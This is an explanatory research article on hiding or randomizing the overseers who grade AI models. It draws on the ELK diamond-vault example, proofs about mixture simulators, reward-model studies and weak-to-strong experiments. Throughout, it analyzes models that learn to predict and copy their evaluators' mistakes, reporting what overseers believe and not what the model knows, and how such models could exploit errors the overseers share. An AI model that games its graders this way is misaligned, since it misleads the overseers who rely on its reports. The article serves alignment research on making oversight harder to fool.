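# Randomized or undisclosed overseers as a defense against AI models that learn to predict their evaluators

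## Why would anyone hide or vary the overseers of an AI model?

Developers shape the behavior of large AI models mostly by grading it. A model first learns to predict a very large body of text. Then an overseer (a person, a team, or another AI model standing in for them) grades the model's answers, and an optimization procedure adjusts the model so that it gives more answers like those that earned high grades.

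An overseer grades a model's answers based on what the overseer believes, which is sometimes wrong. The model can earn high grades by reporting what it knows, or by predicting what the overseer will think and saying that. Randomized and undisclosed oversight are proposals for making that prediction harder. The developer draws each overseer at random from a varied pool, or keeps the evaluation procedure secret, so that the model has no single known judge to learn to predict. It is unclear whether this teaches the model to answer honestly or only to predict a more complicated judge.

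### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard illustration of the problem. In its hypothetical example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so the system searches for actions to take. Its central component, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether such footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage is rated highly.

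Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and the footage would still look perfect. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering, since without the screen the camera would show an empty pedestal. In this sense, it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but one of their informal tests is whether some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and the model performs better as a result.

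If the owner could get a truthful answer from the predictor about whether the diamond is still there, tampering would no longer be rewarded. A second component, the reporter, is therefore added to read the predictor's internal computation and turn what the predictor knows into answers. The reporter must be trained too, but nobody can correctly label the cases that matter most, the ones where people are fooled. People can label easy cases, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault, because the overseers understand everything that happens and any tampering is crude enough to notice. The hope is that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still do so when the questions become hard.

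Two different reporters would pass this training. An honest reporter (Christiano and colleagues call it the "direct translator") answers from what the model knows. The predictor might store what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The honest reporter finds the diamond among those points and picks the matching phrase. An overseer simulator (their "human simulator") uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that conclusion as its answer.

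On every easy question the person's conclusion is correct, so the honest reporter and the overseer simulator give the same answers and receive the same score. When there is a screen in front of the lens and they are asked whether the diamond is on its pedestal, the honest reporter answers no and the overseer simulator answers yes. No training example distinguishes them, and adding more easy questions does not help.

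Better overseers do not reliably separate an honest reporter from one that imitates a human viewer either. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, tamper on purpose, and label the footage, since that person knows which trick was used. This catches a reporter that imitates a casual viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter still misses tricks that rely on physics no person understands.

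### What separates an honest answer from a predicted verdict

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes stand for an agent's decision and its payoff. Let *Y* be the fact in question, say whether the diamond is in the vault. When the overseers cannot observe *Y*, no arrow runs directly from *Y* to the model's score. The score depends on the overseer's best guess about *Y*. With this in place the two reporters have short definitions:

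- An honest reporter gives the value of *Y* that is most probable by the model's own beliefs, given what the model observes.
- An overseer simulator gives the value of *Y* that the overseer considers most probable, given what the overseer observes.

Honesty in this sense is a weaker requirement than truth. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen err and the referee repeats their call, the referee is honest but wrong. Because a model that knows little can still be honest, Friedl and colleagues make honesty the goal rather than requiring every answer to be true.

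Only the second definition mentions the overseer, so replacing the overseer with one who sees different evidence may change the simulator's correct output but does not change the honest answer. Most of the case for varying overseers depends on this difference.

### Why training may favor the simulator

Even a tie would be worrying, but Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, gives two reasons to think that training favors the simulator.

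One reason is that overseers make predictable mistakes when they label training data. Suppose they label 10,000 questions and get 50 wrong, all because of the same error, such as trusting a camera with a smudged lens. A model that answers honestly loses points on those 50 questions, while a model that has learned to predict the overseers' mistakes loses none. Training therefore favors predicting the overseers, even before anyone asks a hard question.

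A model may also learn to predict its overseer because this can be simpler than learning to report honestly, even when every training label is correct. Many useful tasks, such as trading stocks or negotiating, already require a model to predict people, so it has most of the abilities it needs to work out what an overseer will say. Honest reporting may require the model to learn a new way of translating its internal representations into ordinary language, and nothing guarantees that this translation is simple.

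Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about overseer errors. First, if the overseer makes mistakes during training, and the way those mistakes arise can be learned, then every "robustly capable" model is an overseer simulator. "Robustly capable" means that the model acts optimally under every change in its environment. No real system does this, so the theorem describes a limiting case. Second, if the overseer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any one of the models that perform equally well, training may still produce the simulator. The second theorem shows that this is possible but does not give a probability.

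Christiano reported that a large fraction of the optimists among machine learning researchers expected sufficiently smart models to generalize to honest reporting, while many alignment researchers were very skeptical of the whole project. He thought some approach could probably deal with both of the reasons he gave, though further obstacles remained.

Other methods address overseers' errors without hiding the overseers. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when an overseer is confident that it is wrong, training an AI critic to point out how the overseer might be mistaken, and rechecking the few training examples that disproportionately influence the reporter. They think error rates as low as one in a billion may be achievable with enough care, though the economy argument would still stand even then.

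### Four ways to hide an overseer

Friedl and colleagues distinguish systematic mistakes, which a model can learn, from noisy ones, which it cannot predict. They write that the model may still have an incentive to be honest when the mistakes are noisy. Hiding or varying the overseer is meant to make systematic mistakes unpredictable too. If one overseer in twelve trusts a smudged camera and the model cannot tell who will judge it, copying that overseer's mistake loses points whenever one of the other eleven is the judge.

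Proposals of this kind differ in what they conceal. One approach is a hidden draw from a published overseer pool, in which the model may know every member of the pool but not which of them will score a given answer. It works like an oral exam for which a history department publishes a list of twelve examiners and draws one by lot that morning. Candidates can study all twelve examiners' books and favorite questions, but they cannot tailor their preparation to the one they will face.

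The department could also keep the list of examiners secret, so that candidates would have to guess what sort of people might be on it. Or it could name the examiners but conceal the syllabus and the marking scheme. Both correspond to secret procedures in AI training, where the developer withholds the pool of overseers, the criteria or the scoring rule from the model.

Choosing overseers at random and keeping them secret protect against different things. Random selection keeps working even if the model knows the method and every past draw, because the next draw is still uncertain. But it doesn't hide what all the overseers have in common. If they all believe the same wrong date for a treaty, a model that has learned this can give the wrong date and be marked correct. Secrecy can hide even shared beliefs like this one, but only until information about the overseers gets out. A model in training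 is graded on a great many answers, and it can infer from those grades what the overseers believe.

Finally, the department could invite an outside examiner to question some candidates after the grades are final. As long as candidates never learn the results, this examiner doesn't influence how they prepare, but can discover that a candidate with top marks knows only what the regular examiners like to hear. Developers can test AI models in the same way, with overseers they hold back from training. Benchmark organizers routinely do something similar. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, report top scores only on private or semi-private task sets to reduce overfitting. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) considers a related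 check for the vault. If an AI tampers with one sensor, people might deploy other sensors or run experiments later and notice that something is wrong. A reserve overseer can detect a simulator but doesn't help train an honest reporter. If developers start retraining the model until the reserve overseer is satisfied, that overseer becomes one of the training overseers.

Christiano and colleagues favor having many independent sensors, but they do not want to depend on them, because the sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system and because depending on them leaves people in an ongoing contest with their own AI. The same objection applies to overseers, since hiding one relies on the model being unable to work out something its developers know.

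Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. During training, they tell the model what kind of evaluator is scoring each answer, and at deployment they describe an ideal evaluator to it. In a small arithmetic experiment, this cut the average rate at which a model wrongly approved users' sums from 47.9% to 21.6%, although the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs.

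### Two predictions

Supporters of a varied, hidden pool of overseers can expect it to favor honest reporting by making overseers harder to simulate. An overseer simulator needs a working model of each overseer it might face, including that overseer's knowledge, habits and blind spots. An honest reporter doesn't need these models, so adding overseers to the pool doesn't make its task harder. If the pool is varied enough, and if training penalizes complexity or computation, honest reporting should at some point become the less demanding way to score well.

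The rival prediction is that when the model cannot tell who will judge, it can predict the pool's average verdict instead of simulating each overseer separately. Such a reporter would be a mixture simulator, and the average may be no harder to learn than a single overseer's opinion. Christiano and colleagues leaned toward this view in a footnote about using many people as labelers. They recommended having each person label the cases they understand, treated the group's knowledge as one combined human model, and did not expect this to change the basic picture.

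Hiding which overseer will judge an answer should discourage a model from copying the mistakes of any one overseer. This should hold whether the model becomes an honest reporter, which says what it knows, or a mixture simulator, which predicts what overseers in the pool would say. The two would differ when every overseer makes the same mistake. For example, if a diamond has been stolen but twelve guards all watch doctored footage that shows it on its pedestal, an honest reporter would still say the diamond is gone. A mixture simulator would say it is there, because that is what all twelve guards would say.

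## What does a model learn when a hidden, randomly drawn overseer scores each answer?

When the overseer is drawn at random and kept hidden, the mixture simulator's expected reward is at least as high as the honest reporter's on every question, and higher on questions where a wrong answer is more popular among the overseers than the truth.

### Expected reward depends only on the average verdict

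Suppose the developer picks overseer *i* from the pool with probability *pᵢ*. Let *aᵢ*(*x*, *y*) be that overseer's verdict on answer *y* to question *x*: 1 for approval, 0 for rejection, or a number in between if the overseer approves only some of the time. The draw doesn't depend on the answer, and nothing in the question gives away who will judge. The expected reward for the answer is then

*R*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ *pᵢ* · *aᵢ*(*x*, *y*)

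This sum is the pool's average approval of the answer, weighted by how often each overseer serves. Nothing else about the pool affects it. If two of three equally likely overseers approve an answer, its expected reward is 2/3. It would also be 2/3 if a single overseer rolled a six-sided die and approved the answer on a roll of 1 to 4.

A mixture simulator, by definition, gives the answer with the highest average approval across the possible overseers. No reporter without information about which overseer was drawn can score higher on average, so the honest reporter can at most tie. It ties when no answer has higher average approval than the truth. Otherwise, its average score is lower by the difference in approval between the truth and the most approved answer.

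Stricter voting does not necessarily help. If the developer draws two overseers independently and rewards an answer only when both approve, the expected reward is the square of the average approval. Squaring lowers any reward between 0 and 1 but keeps the answers in the same order.

### An example with three overseers

Suppose an honest reporter knows the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and three overseers are equally likely to judge it. All three overseers are right on 900 questions. On another 60, exactly one overseer is wrong, and each overseer is wrong on 20 of these. On the last 40, all three believe the wrong answer. Each overseer is therefore wrong on 60 questions in total.

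The table shows how many approvals each reporter can expect, first when the model knows which overseer will judge every answer and then when the draw is hidden.

| Questions | Number | Honest, known overseer | Best simulator, known overseer | Honest, hidden draw | Best simulator, hidden draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All overseers right | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| One overseer wrong | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
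| All overseers wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 940 | 1,000 | 940 | 980 |

When the overseer is known, the simulator copies all 60 of that person's mistakes and scores 100%, while the honest reporter scores 94%. When the overseer is hidden and randomly drawn, an error that only one overseer makes is approved a third of the time, while the true answer is approved two thirds of the time. The simulator now does best by giving the true answer on those 60 questions, and its score falls to 98%.

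Hiding the draw leaves the honest reporter's score at 94% but cuts the simulator's lead from 6 points to 4. The remaining 4 points come entirely from errors the overseers share, so adding more overseers who make the same 40 mistakes would not reduce the lead further. If the pool had no shared errors, the two reporters would tie, and the outcome would depend on which one is easier to reach through training.

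### When the model predicts labels or scores

Many training methods ask the model to predict the overseer's label instead of rewarding it for an approved answer. The model loses more points the further its prediction is from that label. The average label across overseers still determines the best prediction, but a model that reports honestly now also loses points when an individual overseer makes an error.

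Under log loss, the model assigns a probability *q*(*y*) to each possible label and loses −log₂ *q*(*y*) bits when the overseer gives label *y*. It loses little if it considered that label likely and a lot if it considered it unlikely. Let *m*(*y*) be the mixture distribution, the probability that a randomly drawn overseer gives label *y*. The expected loss has two parts:

expected log loss = *H*(*m*) + KL(*m* ‖ *q*)

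- *H*(*m*) is the entropy of the mixture. It measures how much the pool disagrees, and every model pays it because nobody can predict the draw.
- KL(*m* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals Σ *m*(*y*) log₂(*m*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)). It is the extra loss from predicting *q* when the labels follow *m*, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true distribution of outcomes achieves the lowest expected loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces such rules to meteorology, where Glenn Brier in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. These rules reward a forecaster for reporting honest beliefs about the outcome, so when the outcome is an overseer's label, they reward honest beliefs about the overseer.

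In the three-overseer example, if the honest reporter gives the truth a probability of 99%, it loses about 412 bits over the 1,000 questions, whether or not the model knows who will judge. A perfect simulator loses nothing against a known overseer and about 55 bits under the hidden draw. Its lead therefore shrinks from 412 bits to 357, or by 13%, while its lead in approvals shrank by a third. Most of the difference between these two reductions comes from the 60 questions with one mistaken overseer. On those questions, the simulator correctly predicts a two-to-one split, while the honest reporter is too confident of approval and loses about 1.3 bits more per question. The simulator's most probable label on those questions is still the truth.

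Squared error behaves in a similar way. If overseer *i* gives an answer the score *sᵢ* and the model predicts *r*, then

Σᵢ *pᵢ*(*r* − *sᵢ*)² = (*r* − *s̄*)² + Σᵢ *pᵢ*(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²

where *s̄* is the pool's mean score. The last term is the variance among the overseers, which no prediction can remove. The term before it is zero only when the model predicts the mean. If the three overseers score an answer 1, 1 and 0, the best prediction is 2/3.

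A lead of this size matters because it grows with the data. In *a problem and three ideas* (2021), Christiano argues that when labels contain errors, even a small advantage in fitting them eventually outweighs any bias in training toward honest reporting. He illustrates such biases with the number of bits needed to describe each reporter, 10,000 for the honest one and 1,000 for the simulator. Suppose a varied pool of overseers reversed those figures, so that the honest reporter was 9,000 bits simpler. With a lead of 357 bits per thousand questions, the simulator would make up the difference after about 25,000 questions. Real training doesn't involve counting bits this literally, but the honest reporter's advantage in simplicity would still be fixed, while its penalty for fitting the labels less well would grow with each question.

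### Reward models trained on many annotators

Developers already use something close to a hidden draw when they train language models on human feedback. They collect judgments from many annotators, usually by asking which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict those judgments, normally without information about who made each one. The reward model then scores answers during reinforcement learning.

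Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context", information that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a reward model trained on numerical scores with squared error converges to the mean score across annotators, as the formula above implies.

Comparisons between answers lead to a slightly different average. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring *y* to *z* rises with *y*'s score minus *z*'s. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, this method ranks answers by Borda score, a measure from voting theory. This is the probability that a randomly drawn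 annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted win rate matches its win rate in the data. Since a higher score always predicts a higher win rate, the fitted scores put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

Borda scores don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers the benefit by one unit for 80% of students and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. This raises the mean benefit, but 80% of annotators prefer the answer without the grants, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove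 that no method can always recover the mean benefit from comparisons alone.

The developer therefore chooses which average to use. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss function. If every annotator makes the same mistake, the mistaken answer wins whichever of these choices the developer makes.

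Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what a reward model learns from two kinds of overseer. They used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a combined model on both, without telling the combined model which standard applied. Then they measured how often each model preferred a jailbroken response, in which a chatbot complies with a harmful request, to a safe one. The helpfulness model did so 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model also fell between the other two in accuracy at judging helpfulness. Both results are roughly what a compromise between the two standards would produce.

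A reward model can also learn how much the overseers in a pool disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained versions that predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, the answers explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The model had detected the conflict between the two standards without labels identifying them. When another version scored answers by the low end of their predicted range, its jailbreak rate fell from 32.1% to 13.4%.

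Ordinary reward models approximate the pool's average much less closely than the theory allows. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a widely used reward model trained on single-annotator choices. For 150 pairs of answers, three annotators estimated how many people in ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates was 0.80 for questions with one correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several.

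Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair of answers. Annotators disagreed substantially on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, mostly over matters such as length and style. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on every individual judgment and tested whether a small gap between the scores of two answers indicated that annotators were split. The gap identified divisive pairs slightly worse than chance, with results between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. Models that predicted a distribution of judgments reached 0.58 to 0.65.

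These results limit what the theory can predict about a real training run. A reward model with finite data may miss that the pool is split on a question, and the policy trained on it would then learn the reward model's mistakes as well as the pool's. But this failure does not particularly favor honest reporting, because a mixture simulator only needs to identify the more popular answer, and the ordinary reward models did that about as well as the distributional ones.

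Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify small differences in the learned score. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues describe, it multiplies an answer's original probability by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training favors higher rewards. With a large *β*, a slight preference for a shared error can make that wrong answer almost certain.

### What randomness still changes

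With a hidden draw, the expected reward is still the pool's average score, but each reward is noisier. If two of three overseers approve an answer, the model sometimes receives 1 and sometimes 0, so it needs more attempts to learn that the average is 2/3.

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of noise in REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each action more or less likely according to the rewards that follow it. The paper proves that noise averaging zero leaves the expected update unchanged. The noise does add variance, which halves when the number of attempts doubles. The theorem assumes the noise is equally strong everywhere, whereas overseers disagree more on some questions than on others. The expected update still stays the same as long as the disagreements average out for each answer. The paper also shows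 that a systematic bias in the reward, which includes errors the overseers share, can distort the update no matter how many attempts are averaged.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a noisy grader by a single number, *J*, the probability that it approves a correct answer minus the probability that it approves a wrong one. In their model, correct answers take over if *J* is positive and wrong answers take over if it is negative, while the size of *J* affects only how fast this happens. They confirmed the change of direction at zero by training a small language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

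In the three-overseer example, *J* is 1 when all overseers are right. When one is wrong, *J* is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the model still learns the truth, but more slowly. When all three are wrong, *J* is −1, and training pushes the model toward the error as reliably as a perfect grader would push it toward the truth. With one mistaken overseer in a pool of twelve, *J* would be 10/12, so an isolated error slows learning less in a larger pool.

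The noise also depends on how the developer draws overseers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. A developer could draw one overseer for the whole group or a new one for each answer. Both give every answer the same expected reward, but the second compares answers scored by different overseers.

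Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared similar arrangements by corrupting the unit tests that graded programs written by language models. They reversed the results for a whole group of programs 10% of the time in one condition, and for each program separately at the same rate in another. One model finished with a score of 0.883 under group noise, 0.863 under separate noise and 0.884 with clean grading. Another scored 0.895, 0.835 and 0.884 respectively. The difference suggests that one overseer should judge all the answers in a group, but its size is uncertain because some conditions had only one or two training runs.

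Plesner and colleagues also found that group noise of up to 20% reduced performance by less than one percentage point on average, and 30% reduced it by about two, although their confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. This fits the idea that noise mainly slows learning, since a model that learns more slowly falls further behind in a training run of fixed length.

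*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports greater harm from noise. Label noise of 20% to 30% measurably reduced performance, and there was no safe threshold. At 50% noise, every improved algorithm tested still did 3.1% to 7.3% worse than ordinary GRPO with clean data.

The difference between the two kinds of noise may explain part of this disagreement. Plesner and colleagues resampled their errors each time a question came up, so a model given the same question again would usually receive correct feedback. A wrong label in a dataset is repeated every time the model trains on it. With a hidden, randomly drawn overseer, errors specific to one overseer act like the resampled noise, while errors that the overseers share act like wrong labels because they persist from draw to draw.

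## Does a varied pool cost more to simulate than one overseer?

A mixture simulator scores at least as well as an honest reporter, so a varied pool can favor honesty only by making simulation more demanding. Developers can add a penalty for those demands to the training loss, so that when two reporters fit the labels equally well, training favors the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues analyze two such penalties, one for complexity (the length of the description a reporter needs) and one for the computation it does to answer a question. They considered a single human overseer, and for each penalty they found a situation in which training would still favor the simulator.

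### Penalties for complexity and computation

An overseer simulator has to model how a person thinks, including every concept the person uses and how those concepts depend on one another. An honest reporter seems to need less, because it translates the predictor's internal concepts into human ones and can leave out how people reason with them. A penalty for complexity should therefore favor the honest reporter.

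However, the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more sophisticated, while the model of a person stays the same size, so beyond some point the simulator is the simpler reporter. For example, the dictionary needed to count the people in a room is short if the predictor represents the room as solid objects. It gets longer with each further layer of representation, such as molecules, atoms or fields, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this.

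One example is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The people in this world see only how many cells are on, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one that drifts diagonally. An honest reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. A simulator stores only how the objects behave, so the larger the patterns, the less space it needs relative to the honest reporter. The simulator's relative advantage in computation grows too, because the honest reporter has to check every cell of a pattern.

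A penalty for computation looks more promising in other settings. A simulator has to reason through the whole human model to answer even one question, while an honest reporter can reuse computation the predictor has already done, and this saving may grow with the predictor. The saving disappears if the training questions are easy to reason about in human terms. Developers could add harder questions, but neither the simulator nor the honest reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message in the footage means. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly built dataset would give the honest reporter a large enough speed advantage.

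They did not calculate what a pool of overseers would add to either cost. Extending their argument to a pool gives different answers depending on whether the overseers make mistakes. This extension is untested, and its pool sizes and costs are only illustrative.

### If no overseer makes a mistake

If a developer removes every error from the training labels, twelve overseers will give the same correct answer to every question they judge. A reporter can then fit all the data by simulating just one of them, without any information about the other eleven. Adding a hundred more overseers with different backgrounds and temperaments doesn't change this, because their differences don't affect the labels. A larger pool could even make simulation easier, since training can produce a reporter that simulates whichever member is simplest to describe.

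Overseers may avoid mistakes by judging only what they understand, which would defeat a simulator of one overseer but not the stronger simulator from the vault example, which checks for every trick a person could think of. If an engineer labels the questions about cameras and a locksmith labels the questions about doors, a simulator of the engineer would fail on the doors. The stronger simulator would pass because it uses everything people know about the world to work out what happened as well as it can, so it copies nobody's mistakes. If people could think of a hundred software flaws in the vault's camera, to use a number from Christiano and colleagues, it checks all hundred.

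The length of this simulator depends on how much the overseers know in total, so adding an overseer lengthens it only if that overseer knows something the others don't. Varied knowledge also requires more computation. If twelve overseers each knew a hundred flaws that none of the others knew, the simulator would have 1,200 to check. The honest reporter could skip this search, because the predictor must already have identified the flaw to predict the footage. A penalty on computation therefore favors honesty, but only up to a point. The number of checks stays at 1,200 as the predictor grows, while the honest reporter may need more and more computation to translate the predictor's knowledge.

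### If the overseers do make mistakes

When overseers err in different ways, an individual simulator has to learn each one's habits. Christiano's illustrative sizes were 1,000 bits for a simulator and 10,000 for an honest reporter. If 950 of the simulator's bits describe what all the overseers have in common and the other 50 describe one overseer's habits, each extra overseer adds 50 bits.

The figure of 50 is invented, but a low number is plausible. If the predictor already models people in detail, the simulator only has to specify which person to simulate, and picking one out of eight billion takes about 33 bits. Christiano and colleagues chose not to focus on simulators that take this shortcut. Even if developers blocked the shortcut, a simulator that built its own model of people could still be simpler than the honest reporter.

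A simulator of twelve overseers would need 1,550 bits. A simulator of 181 would need 10,000, the same as the honest reporter, so the pool would need more than 181 overseers before the simulator became more complex. Few developers would want to recruit that many people.

The extra bits help only if the model can tell which overseer is judging. In the earlier example, where each overseer was wrong on 60 questions in a thousand, a simulator that could identify the overseer fitted the labels better than the honest reporter by 412 bits per thousand questions. With 200 extra overseers, the simulator would be 1,000 bits longer than the honest reporter, and its better fit would offset that extra length after about 2,400 questions.

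If the model can't tell which overseer was drawn, copying one overseer's mistakes is no longer worthwhile. A mixture simulator can then leave out the descriptions of individual overseers and keep only the 950 bits they share, which makes it simpler than a simulator of any single overseer.

To find the pool's exact average, a model might have to simulate every overseer on every question, which takes more computation than simulating one. But when all the overseers make the same mistake, the model can get the pool's verdict by simulating any one of them. These are the questions on which the simulator scores higher than the honest reporter.

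This reasoning has two qualifications. First, when the model predicts labels instead of giving answers for approval, information about the individual overseers helps it predict which questions will divide them. In the earlier example, a simulator that has only the pool's usual answer, and gives it a probability of 98% every time, loses about 141 bits per thousand questions. One that has the pool's exact split on each question loses 55. The extra information therefore reduces the loss by 86 bits per thousand questions, though it changes only the model's confidence.

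Second, the average isn't always simple. If the pool contains two factions of similar size, the most popular answer may depend on what each believes and how many members it has. The simulator then has to represent both factions, though it still doesn't need to model each person separately.

Disclosing the judge and hiding it therefore each have a drawback for the developer. If the model knows who is judging, simulating the whole pool takes a lot of compute, but the model gets higher scores in return. If the judge is hidden, simulating each overseer separately no longer has an advantage, so the model simulates an average overseer instead, which takes less compute.

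### Varied information instead of varied opinion

Christiano has suggested another way to make simulation harder, which is to use both a simple and a complex labeling process. In the simple process, someone at the scene answers the question. In the complex process, the developer collects camera footage, answers from many people and records from computer programs, then uses all of it to find the best answer, possibly with help from AI systems.

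The two processes agree on most training questions. The developer also includes some questions that the simple process gets wrong and the complex process gets right. Christiano suggested there might be one such question for every ten that both processes get right. A simulator of the simple process gets these questions wrong, so a successful simulator has to predict the complex process, which takes 2,000 bits in his illustration.

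That is still 8,000 bits less than the honest reporter requires, so Christiano added a second idea to offset the honest reporter's bits. The model learns two ways of answering, one for use and the other for comparison, and training requires them to agree on the questions that the simple process answers correctly. If one is honest and the other predicts what people say, their agreement contains a lot of information. A model that contains information about what words mean already contains much about how people will use them, so it needs fewer bits to describe people. In Christiano's example, this saves 10,000 bits.

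Leaving aside the model of the world, which every option needs, the costs are as follows:

- An honest reporter paired with a simulator of the simple process costs 11,000 bits and saves 10,000, for a total of 1,000.
- A simulator of the complex process, used for both sets of answers, costs 2,000 bits and saves nothing.
- A simulator of the complex process paired with one of the simple process costs at least 2,000 bits. It would beat the honest pair only if their agreement saved more than 1,000 bits.

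Christiano thought the third pair would save much less than that, because the complex process usually confirms the simple one. On these numbers the honest reporter comes out 1,000 bits ahead, but he acknowledged that the result depends on heroic assumptions. He was most hopeful when the complex process involves AI systems, since a model cannot easily simulate another model of its own size.

Consulting many people can produce a correct label where drawing one of them at random usually would not. Suppose eleven guards watch a doctored video feed and a twelfth sees a thief leave by the back door with the diamond. If the developer draws one guard at random to label the question, the label is "stolen" only one time in twelve, and a mixture simulator learns to answer that the diamond is safe. If the developer first hears all twelve and works out who is right, the label is "stolen" every time.

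Hearing all twelve guards would help much less if they had all watched the same doctored feed and differed only in how suspicious they were. Different information can correct a shared error if the developer combines it before labeling the question, but a random draw wastes most of it. A thief who deceived every guard and every sensor would still fool the simulator of the complex process.

### What happens when errors are easier or harder to imitate

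If this account is right, a model should discard errors it can't predict and learn the ones it can. Burns and colleagues (2023) tested this with single overseers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones to see whether a student could outperform its supervisor. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, which is 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on correct labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family and are far weaker than current ones, but the experiments separate kinds of error that occur together in real overseers.

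In one experiment, the supervisor and the student were both simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features in that representation. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. Burns and colleagues compared three sets of labels:

- With the supervisor's own labels, the student improved little on the supervisor and learned many of its mistakes.
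- With correct labels flipped at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With the supervisor's labels plus random noise, the student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the noise.

The last arrangement is closest to a hidden draw because it adds unpredictable errors to predictable ones. The student recovered from the noise but did no better than the original supervisor, much as a mixture simulator would.

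Burns and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the labels in their main experiments. The strong models then imitated their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but didn't perform any better in the end. This was a preliminary trial without careful tuning, but it is close to a direct test of whether making an overseer harder to simulate leads to better answers.

Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question that revealed the supervisor's opinion. The students then recovered only 0.002 of the performance gap on average, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. A training method that encourages the student to trust its own confident answers had recovered about 0.8 on the original tasks, but it recovered only 0.046 when the opinion was revealed, with wide variation between tasks. Preventing a model from seeing its judge's opinion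 is therefore valuable, even though adding noise to that opinion did not help.

Other experiments held the error rate fixed and varied which questions had wrong labels. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the mistakes much faster than they learned a weak model's usual ones. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. Two pools with equally accurate members could therefore train very different reporters, depending on how easy their errors are to learn.

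Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' labels, and *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) found the same trend. Burns and colleagues warned against relying on this trend, which might suggest that stronger models naturally become more honest. Their students had no practice imitating small language models, whereas models trained on human writing get a lot of practice predicting people. Human overseers could therefore be much easier for a future model to simulate than the supervisors were for these students.

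### Why a student that can copy its teacher gains nothing

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem that fits these results. It applies to models that predict a number and learn by minimizing squared error:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the misfit.

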